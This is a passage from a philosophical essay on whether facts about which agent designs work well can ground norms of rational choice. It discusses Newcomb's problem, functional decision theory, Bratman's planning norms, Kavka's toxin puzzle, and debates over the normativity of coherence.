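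### Good dispositions that lead to bad acts

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argued against Gauthier that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man might do well to take a drug that makes him briefly insane, because threats would no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Someone who is known to ignore threats is in a similar position. The disposition protects them as long as nobody threatens them, but it could be fatal if somebody did.

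Defenders of taking both boxes apply this to Newcomb's problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality she foresees, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis, who quotes them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, prefers to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", because the choice does not cause the reward. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* extends the point to beliefs with a hypothetical case in which people are rewarded for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. In a world full of such rewards, the best design would accept fallacies. Premise 4 implies that the fallacies would then be good reasoning, which is hard to believe.

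In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a blackmailer who wants only $1 to keep a ruinous secret. The victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, since it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. He admits he can't prove this from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), describes a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would go right. If she had predicted that you would go left, there would be no bomb. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody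 will ever respond to what you do. According to functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it. Before the prediction, this is an excellent policy, because it almost always saves $100 and is worth the risk unless burning to death is as bad as losing $100 trillion trillion.

The researcher Abram Demski replies that a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it. He would therefore judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. A builder should judge a design this way, because the builder doesn't know what the machine will see. But the person in front of the bomb has already seen it, and it is unclear why they should choose as if they had not.

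MacAskill proposes evaluating agents and acts separately, using causal decision theory for both. He can then hold that it is best to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though cooperating is the wrong act. If he is right, premise 4 is false as a claim about acts, and the design argument supports only norms about what kind of agent to be.

This matters little for norms like transitivity, because an agent with circular preferences about pizza loses money through its own trades, whatever anyone predicts about it. It matters more for resolute choice, which saves an agent from a sure loss only if the agent sticks to a plan it would now prefer to drop.

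### Whether the best design is the only one

Before premise 4 can turn one-boxing into a norm, premise 3 requires every workable design to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best everywhere. One of their examples is a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to any agent that she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she too is right 99 per cent of the time, and a machine will meet her once and Newcomb's predictor once. Its average winnings are:

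| Machine's choice in Newcomb's problem | From the predictor | From the mind reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | $990,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |

The builder should now make the machine take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the mind reader's payment depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. They have not yet found a precise definition of fairness, and a builder can't ignore an unfair environment if the machine will have to work there.

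A builder can also deal with blackmailers and prisoner's dilemmas by changing what the machine wants. Schwarz writes that for a world like ours he would build a follower of causal decision theory "who cares what happens to others". If an agent is so proud that it would rather be ruined than submit, refusing to pay is its best act even after the threat, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that an agent can rationally change its aim itself when doing so would advance its original one.

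Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise. At least two designs therefore work in ordinary environments, so building an agent for them doesn't require one decision theory over the other.

Functional decision theory may not be what a builder would choose even for a single agent. Schwarz imagines a man who knows having children would make him miserable. The man believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children. But a builder designing the man could not change what his father had already done, so a builder who wanted him to have a good life would give him a different rule.

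### How the predictor predicts

In *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem* (2010), Pollock argues that the usual arguments for each choice in Newcomb's problem are incomplete, and that attempts to complete them rely on incorrect principles. He says we can give a more complete argument if we consider how the predictor makes her prediction, and that this argument supports a form of causal decision theory. In earlier work, he had defined the causal probabilities that such a theory needs in terms of objective probabilities instead of an agent's degrees of belief.

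The predictor's method matters to a builder too. As MacAskill points out, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. If she similarly predicts a machine's choice from where it was made, its program has no effect on what she puts in box B, so the builder should make it take both boxes. If she reads the program instead, the program affects her prediction, so the builder should make the machine take only B.

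A builder can reach both conclusions by causal decision theory. A machine that uses the same theory when it reaches the boxes will take both either way, because by then it can't affect the prediction. If the specification includes predictors who read programs, the best machine takes only B, and by premise 4 that is the rational choice, which contradicts Pollock's causal theory. Pollock could leave such predictors out of the specification. This is reasonable for a theory of human choice, but less so for artificial agents, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it will do.

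### Building a creature that plans

Plans raise the same difficulty even without predictors, because an agent may later find that dropping a useful plan looks better than carrying it out. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends norms for plans partly through creature construction, a method that his *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) traces to Paul Grice. One imagines building a series of creatures, each more complex than the last, and asks what each new capacity would do for them. Pollock's series of agents, from bundles of reflexes to makers of lifelong plans, is similar.

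In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why an agent should settle anything in advance instead of waiting until it has to act. One reason is that deliberation takes time, and there may be little time later. Another is that agents need to coordinate with other people and with their own future actions. Plans can do these jobs only if they meet certain requirements:

- Consistency: an agent's plans must fit with one another and with its beliefs. Someone who plans to meet a friend on Sunday afternoon should not also plan to take the afternoon limousine to the airport.
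- Means-end coherence: the agent must fill in the details in time. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening must decide how to get to the airport.
- Stability: the agent should not keep reopening questions that it has settled.

An agent with unlimited time and nobody to coordinate with wouldn't need these norms, and Bratman allows that some agents don't plan. So if the norms can be derived from a design specification at all, that specification must include limited time and a need for coordination.

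Stability is the most controversial of them. Suppose someone is on her way to the theatre and learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. She might enjoy the quartet more, but reconsidering takes time and could upset her other arrangements. It is worthwhile only if a better plan would more than make up for the lost time and disruption. She can't stop to calculate this whenever she learns something new, so she has to rely on habits. For Bratman, such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effects are good enough. These include effects on other people, since friends are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely changes her plans.

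### The charge of rule-worship

A habit that is good in general will sometimes be bad in a particular case. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used this point to object to the view that people should follow whatever rules have the best consequences. Suppose keeping promises is such a rule, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. If good consequences are the only reason for the rule, keeping the promise is what Smart called "superstitious rule-worship".

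Bratman answers that habits determine what is reasonable only when it isn't obvious whether reconsidering would be worthwhile. If it obviously would be, and the agent has no special reason to distrust its own judgement, the agent must reconsider.

A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka tests this answer. A billionaire will give you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. You will know whether you have the money before it is time to drink the toxin, so you will then have no reason to drink it. If you foresee this, you can't form the intention. McClennen thinks you should be resolute by forming the intention and then drinking, since people with this policy get the money. Bratman thinks it would be silly to drink.

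One can defend the drinker against the charge of rule-worship, because everything has happened as she expected and she has no new reason to reconsider. Bratman agrees that agents should normally stick to their intentions when they have learnt nothing new. But the reward was a reason to intend to drink, and it gives her no reason to drink once she has the money.

Bratman suggests that the answer is different for machines, because a designer can install whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run. This may include being resolute in toxin cases. The designer has to justify only the strategy, not each act that results from it. Rule-worship is a problem for a reflective agent, which seeks a justification for both its rules and its acts. So a policy can be right to build into a machine but wrong to recommend to a person, and premise 4 doesn't account for this.

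The distinction also applies among machines. A machine that can ask why it has a rule will discover that the designer chose the rule for its results. If the machine then breaks the rule whenever doing so has better results, it may lose the benefits that made the rule worth installing. The designer could prevent the machine from asking, or give it a reason to follow the rule that still holds when it has to act.

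### A reason to keep to the plan

Bratman later looked for a reason for people to follow the norms of planning in each particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he argues that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why they should, and that the norms reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern itself.

*A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) applies this to the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He can't compare the two, much as Maya can't compare her two jobs. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each decision expresses something he values. But Bratman thinks the young man then governs his life over time less fully than if he had kept to his plan. Gustafsson saw nothing irrational in departing from a plan when one has no preference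 either way. On Bratman's account, the young man has a reason to keep to his plan, provided he cares about governing his own life.

In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that self-governance is a high priority for most people. They have children, take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims, and use their phones to rearrange their plans almost by the minute. Millgram also asks about a battalion commander acting on orders. The commander isn't governing himself, but if he fails to plan for his objective, he seems to make the same mistake as anyone else who fails to plan. An explanation of that mistake based on self-governance would not cover him.

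Bratman remarks that he is discussing only people who care about self-governance. A builder could make a machine care about it too, and the machine would then have a reason to keep to its plans even when it could see that a particular plan was no longer beneficial. But that reason would come from what the machine cares about, whereas premise 4 requires it to follow from the fact that planning is a good design alone.

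## Whether working well makes a rule binding

Suppose that agents work well only if their preferences are transitive, and that an agent that normally has such preferences can complete a circle of trades once, at a cost of a penny. According to premise 4 of the design argument, any feature that all workable designs share is a norm of rational choice, so completing the circle would be irrational. But a fact about which designs work doesn't obviously give this agent a reason to refuse.

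In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way asks whether rationality is normative in the way that morality and prudence are, or only in the way that etiquette and freemasonry are. A Freemason who gets the handshake wrong has broken a rule, but people who don't care about freemasonry can ignore that rule without making a mistake. If the norms of choice are like the handshake rule, premise 4 is true only in a sense that no agent need care about.

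### Norms as advice

The simplest answer is that the norms are advice about reaching goals. An agent that wants money shouldn't pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, because that wastes money. This advice is only as strong as the goal behind it. If the trades cost a penny, the agent has a penny's worth of reason to avoid them, and if someone offers it £5 to complete them, it should. On this view, the design argument identifies habits that usually help an agent reach its goals, and the agent has no further duty to be coherent.

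In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), the philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that there is any duty to be coherent and calls the belief in one the "Myth of Formal Coherence". Suppose someone believes that the shop is open, that it closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. If she has just read the sign on the door and looked at a calendar, her evidence supports giving up the belief that the shop is open. Deciding that today is Tuesday would make her equally consistent, but it would be a mistake. Following her evidence already makes her beliefs consistent, so she does not need a separate norm of consistency. Daoust (2020) writes that Broome and many other philosophers are convinced that people ought to be consistent but cannot find a satisfactory argument for it.

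Vague evidence is a problem for Kolodny. Suppose a forecaster's evidence permits any degree of confidence in rain between 40 and 60 per cent. She may then be 60 per cent confident of rain, or 60 per cent confident of no rain, but something is wrong if she is both. Kolodny could answer that the evidence also bears on the pair of attitudes, since it makes certain that exactly one of rain and no rain will happen. One could also appeal to the forecaster's goals, because the pair exposes her to a Dutch book. That is a good reason to avoid the pair, but again it is advice, and it applies only if she acts on her degrees of belief.

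Kolodny also has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake in its own right. He thinks the feeling comes from what people believe about their reasons. If Jones believes he has conclusive reason to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go, he feels that he ought to go, because as far as he can tell he has reason to. The philosopher Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. The explanation does seem to leave out people like the forecaster, who may have no opinion about what she has reason to believe and still feel that her two figures clash.

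### Ends that give no reasons

If norms are advice, having a goal must give an agent a reason to take the means to it. Joseph Raz denies this in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, pointing out that someone whose goal is to kill an innocent person has no reason at all to buy poison. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees that nobody can create a reason to pursue a goal just by adopting it.

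Raz holds that reasons to take the means come from the value of what they make possible. His example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food, although feeding the child is not one of her ends. This explains why the poisoner has no reason to buy poison. It doesn't explain what has gone wrong when a woman has resolved to buy a car, knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong there whether or not the car is worth buying.

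Broome and the philosopher R. Jay Wallace hold that the norm applies to the combination of her attitudes. She must not intend to buy the car while refusing to make an offer, but she can comply by giving up her intention to buy it. The poisoner can likewise comply by giving up his plan to murder, so the norm never requires him to buy poison. Raz replies that if someone has a reason to avoid a combination, they have a reason to do anything that would avoid it. A guest who must bring either wine or dessert has a reason to buy wine. The poisoner would then have some reason to buy poison, which is the conclusion Broome and Wallace wanted to avoid, though he may have much stronger reasons not to.

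The same problem affects other norms of coherence. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes Raz's objections as special cases of wider worries that Kolodny and Broome explored. For example, an agent with three circular preferences about pizza can become coherent by dropping any one of them. If it had a reason to be coherent as such, it would have some reason to drop each preference, even a sensible one.

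Raz thinks the woman's fault is that she isn't functioning properly as an agent. A designer can easily accept this, but the view separates working properly from having a reason. A landmine that fails to explode under a child's foot has malfunctioned, but nobody thinks it ought to have exploded. A murderer who keeps forgetting to buy poison is a defective agent, but he has no reason to correct the defect. Raz finds this gap between reasons and rationality strange, while Sobel, in *Instrumental Rationality*, can't see what is strange about it. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well, but he doesn't think this fully explains the norm's authority.

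*The Normativity of Rationality*, a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book of the same name, reports his related complaint that it is obscure what a requirement of rationality could be if people need not have any reason to comply with it. The landmine example suggests one clear answer, that it could be a standard for whether something is in working order. The first three premises of the design argument are well suited to establishing such standards. But an agent that learns it has fallen short of one still has to ask whether its ends are worth pursuing before it knows whether it has any reason to change.

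### Norms that come with being an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that some standards for working well bind every agent because they are part of what it is to act. Part of what makes something a house is that it gives shelter, so anyone building a house has to count a leaking roof as a fault. She thinks that action has standards of this kind too. To will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and so to taking the means. Someone who never takes a step towards an end only wishes for it. If she is right, the rule "take the means to your ends" needs no further goal to support it, because any agent that has ends already accepts it.

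In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch replied that one could ask why anybody should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a creature very like an agent but without whatever aim agency requires. If Korsgaard tells a shmagent that it isn't really acting, the shmagent can agree and carry on. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces about to make pretty patterns still needs a reason to play chess, even if playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent.

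Luca Ferrero, among others, answered that people can give up chess but not agency. Anyone who asks why they should be an agent, and weighs the answers, is already acting as one. Enoch responded that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may have no reason to win.

Enoch seems to be right about this, and builders also face his question in practice. A builder who needs to keep a room warm can choose between an agent that plans and a thermostat that doesn't. She may have good reasons to build the thermostat, and the agent's inability to coherently question its own agency is not a reason for her to build the agent.

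Korsgaard's approach also supports fewer norms than the design argument needs. If nothing could be an agent without following a rule, no agent could break the rule, and it would make no sense to tell agents to follow it. Korsgaard avoids this problem by allowing a creature to fall some way short of a norm and still be an agent, just as a shoddy house is still a house. But then agents can have defective preferences. Starlings with circular preferences find food, and Maya can accept a job despite a gap in her preferences. Agency plausibly requires something closer to Cherniak's minimal condition, on which a creature with beliefs and desires must do some of what they recommend but need not do all of it. An agent that completes one circle of trades easily meets that condition.

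### Norms for different kinds of agent

The philosopher Jennifer Morton accepts that norms of deliberation are solutions to practical problems, but she holds that they vary with an agent's capacities and surroundings. In *Reasoning under Scarcity* (2017), she argues that the familiar norms suit agents with limited minds who face moderate scarcity, and that severe scarcity poses different problems that call for different norms. For example, someone with a steady wage does well to make a savings plan and stop reconsidering it, while someone who never knows whether she will eat tomorrow may do better to drop any plan as soon as food turns up.

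In *Epistemology*, Pollock also ties norms to capacities. Like Cherniak, he denies that people should believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because they can't. He writes that he is interested in "real rationality as opposed to ideal rationality".

If norms are relative to kinds of agent, premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because the builder has to compare only designs for one kind of agent in one kind of place. But it is hard to decide how narrow a kind can be. A gambler who is sure that black is due after a run of reds belongs to the kind "people who reason like that", and by the standards of that kind he is reasoning perfectly. Morton's account excludes such a kind because it classifies agents by what they can do and where they live, not by what they happen to do. Even so, it can be unclear whether someone can't reason better or just doesn't.

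*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reports that the economist Itzhak Gilboa counts behaviour as rational for someone if she wouldn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Savage at first made the same choices as most people in Allais's lotteries. After analysing them he decided that he had made a mistake, while Allais stood by such choices. By Gilboa's test, independence was a norm for Savage but not for Allais. The test explains why Savage should conform to independence, since he wanted to. But an agent that can't follow the analysis, or that approves of everything it does, passes automatically, so a builder couldn't use the test to tell good designs from bad ones.

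*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that rationality has a different role for people than for machines. For people, it is a norm for how they ought to reason. Engineers also use rationality as a benchmark, but according to the paper they base it on how people do reason, so a description of human thinking becomes a requirement for machines. They do this partly because people find unpredictable machines frightening, and partly because people need to understand the machines they work with. A doctor, for example, is more likely to trust a computer's prediction if she can see how the computer reached it.

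This is a good account of machines that work closely with people, but it is less true of others, and the paper makes an exception for statistical translation programs. It also shows how a rule can bind a machine without appeal to the machine's own reasons. If the specification requires reasoning that a doctor can follow, even arbitrary features of human thought may become forced features, and a machine without them would fail to meet it. Nobody has written a specification for people, so a person who asks why she should follow a rule needs a different answer.

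The paper also proposes to call machines that maximise utility "ethical" instead of "rational". It argues that once maximising utility is the standard of good conduct, nobody can act rationally but unethically. This confuses two meanings of "utility". In utilitarian moral theory, utility is the good of everyone affected, while in decision theory it represents what a particular agent wants. An embezzler may maximise his own utility by stealing. The norms of choice may therefore bind him as prudence does, but they don't have moral authority.

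### A built-in urge to correct oneself

The question of why an agent should follow a rule arises only if the agent can break it. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, a puzzle about wishful thinking leads Pollock to ask why a designer wouldn't make the rules of reasoning impossible for the agent to break.

His later paper *Irrationality and Cognition*, which he first gave as a talk in 2004, suggests an answer. People can think about their own thinking and redirect it. This lets them overrule a bad inference, but also lets them misdirect their thoughts. Someone who enjoys believing that his business is doing well may decide not to open the accounts. That decision is practical, but it leaves him with a false belief. Pollock traces all irrational belief to the trouble people have overriding likings they acquired by conditioning. Unbreakable rules would prevent such failures, but they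 would also prevent the agent from setting aside a rule that misleads it.

Pollock infers that most of the rules philosophers have proposed describe only how people think by default, and that breaking them can be rational. For example, a student who knows that her long proofs usually contain a mistake may rightly refuse to accept the conclusion of one, even though every step looks correct to her.

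He also gives a new account of why the rules feel binding. People who notice that they have broken one tend to want to correct the mistake, just as speakers usually correct themselves when they hear themselves say "the dogs barks". Pollock calls this "a purely descriptive fact about human cognition". On this view, a theory of rationality describes contingent features of a certain sort of mind, including the feeling that one ought to obey the rules.

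This is a plausible explanation of the feeling, but people feel the same pull towards rules that they would be better off without. Someone who goes back four times to check that the stove is off also feels an urge to put something right. We need more than a description of these urges to tell which ones deserve to be obeyed. The design argument can help, since an urge to resolve contradictions is useful and an urge to keep checking the stove wastes time. But then the urge is justified by its usefulness, so the rule is again a piece of advice.

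A builder could give a machine the same urge, so that it noticed its circular preferences and wanted to remove them. She could equally well give it an urge to correct its handshakes. If Pollock's later view is right, the first three premises of the design argument may still explain why minds have certain rules, but no rule of rationality has as much authority as those rules would have under premise 4.

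### Whether the argument uses the rules it defends

Hitchcock raises a different problem for anyone who tries to base norms on how minds came about. The theory of evolution can't justify the norms of human reasoning by showing that natural selection produced them, because scientists took those norms for granted when they developed and tested the theory. Hitchcock compares this with the logician Gottlob Frege's arguments against basing logic on psychology. He adds that evolution also leaves useless features behind, such as the appendix and male nipples, and human reasoning may contain similar leftovers.

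Hitchcock presents design as Pollock's solution. It deals with the leftovers, because a designer can ask whether each feature is needed, but it does not fully escape the circularity, because designers reason too. Pollock uses Church's theorem to show that agents must be ready to take conclusions back, and the theorem's proof relies on logic. His memory argument relies on arithmetic and on an estimate of human memory, which scientists could reach only by generalising from evidence. Someone who seriously doubted logic, arithmetic or generalisation would have no reason to accept either argument.

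This circularity affects only the norms that an argument uses, though, and most of the disputed norms of choice are not among them. To show that the pizza eater loses 3p a round, one needs subtraction and the fact that she would rather keep her money, but not the assumption that preferences in general should be transitive. Likewise, the calculation of how much an agent must remember if it violates independence doesn't assume independence. Arguments for expected utility are more likely to be circular, because builders often rank designs by expected value.

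Even where the argument is circular, it can explain something. An engineer can use logic to work out why machines that reason logically find their way home more often than machines that don't. Her explanation may be correct and useful, though it wouldn't persuade anyone who rejected logic. The design argument can therefore extend norms that people already accept to new cases, but it can't supply the first norms.

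### Rational choice as a custom

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) denies that rational choice was ever forced. It compares a person's mind to a language model trained on that person's culture. On this theory, people act by completing patterns, which means answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A norm is behaviour that a community conventionally encourages or discourages, with sanctions that range from a frown to a prison sentence.

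Rational choice is then one custom among many. People in communities such as economics and engineering learn to list the options, work out their consequences and pick the option with the highest expected value, and their colleagues enforce this procedure. Leibo and colleagues give the examples of an economist whose paper is rejected for violating the axioms of expected utility and a manager who gets into trouble for making a decision without a cost-benefit analysis. They also observe that standards of argument differ between disciplines, with logic preferred in some and narrative in others. If rationality were the same everywhere, one might expect these standards to converge.

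Their best evidence that people can do without the procedure comes from Hadza bow makers in East Africa. Expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most people in the study defended their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Yet hunting with these bows provides most of the meat in their diet. The makers follow inherited knowledge instead of calculating what each change to the bow would do.

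This is good evidence against the claim that every successful agent must calculate expected values, but not evidence that circular preferences are harmless. The arguments about sure loss concern which choices an agent makes, not how it arrives at them, and a tradition can produce coherent choices without anyone calculating. Bow makers may have compared designs over many generations. Leibo and colleagues allow that norms spread partly because they work, especially where a community checks its beliefs against the physical world.

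They also argue that their theory is simpler than theories of rational choice, because nobody has to specify an agent's utilities in advance. But the theory starts instead with a network that has already absorbed a whole culture. That may be a more realistic starting point than a utility function, but it assumes so much that it is doubtful the theory is any simpler.

A rule that is a custom may be either arbitrary or forced. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. The choice of side is arbitrary, but any country with busy roads needs everyone to keep to the same side. Some norms of choice may be arbitrary in the same way. Requiring a written cost-benefit analysis, for instance, is one of several ways to make a manager explain a decision. Avoiding circular trades is more like keeping to the same side, because an agent that trades in circles loses money even in a culture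 that approves of such trades.

If sanctions are the only reason to follow a rule, an economist choosing her own pension in private has no reason to satisfy the axioms. But if her choices would waste her savings, she has a reason to change them even if no colleague ever finds out.
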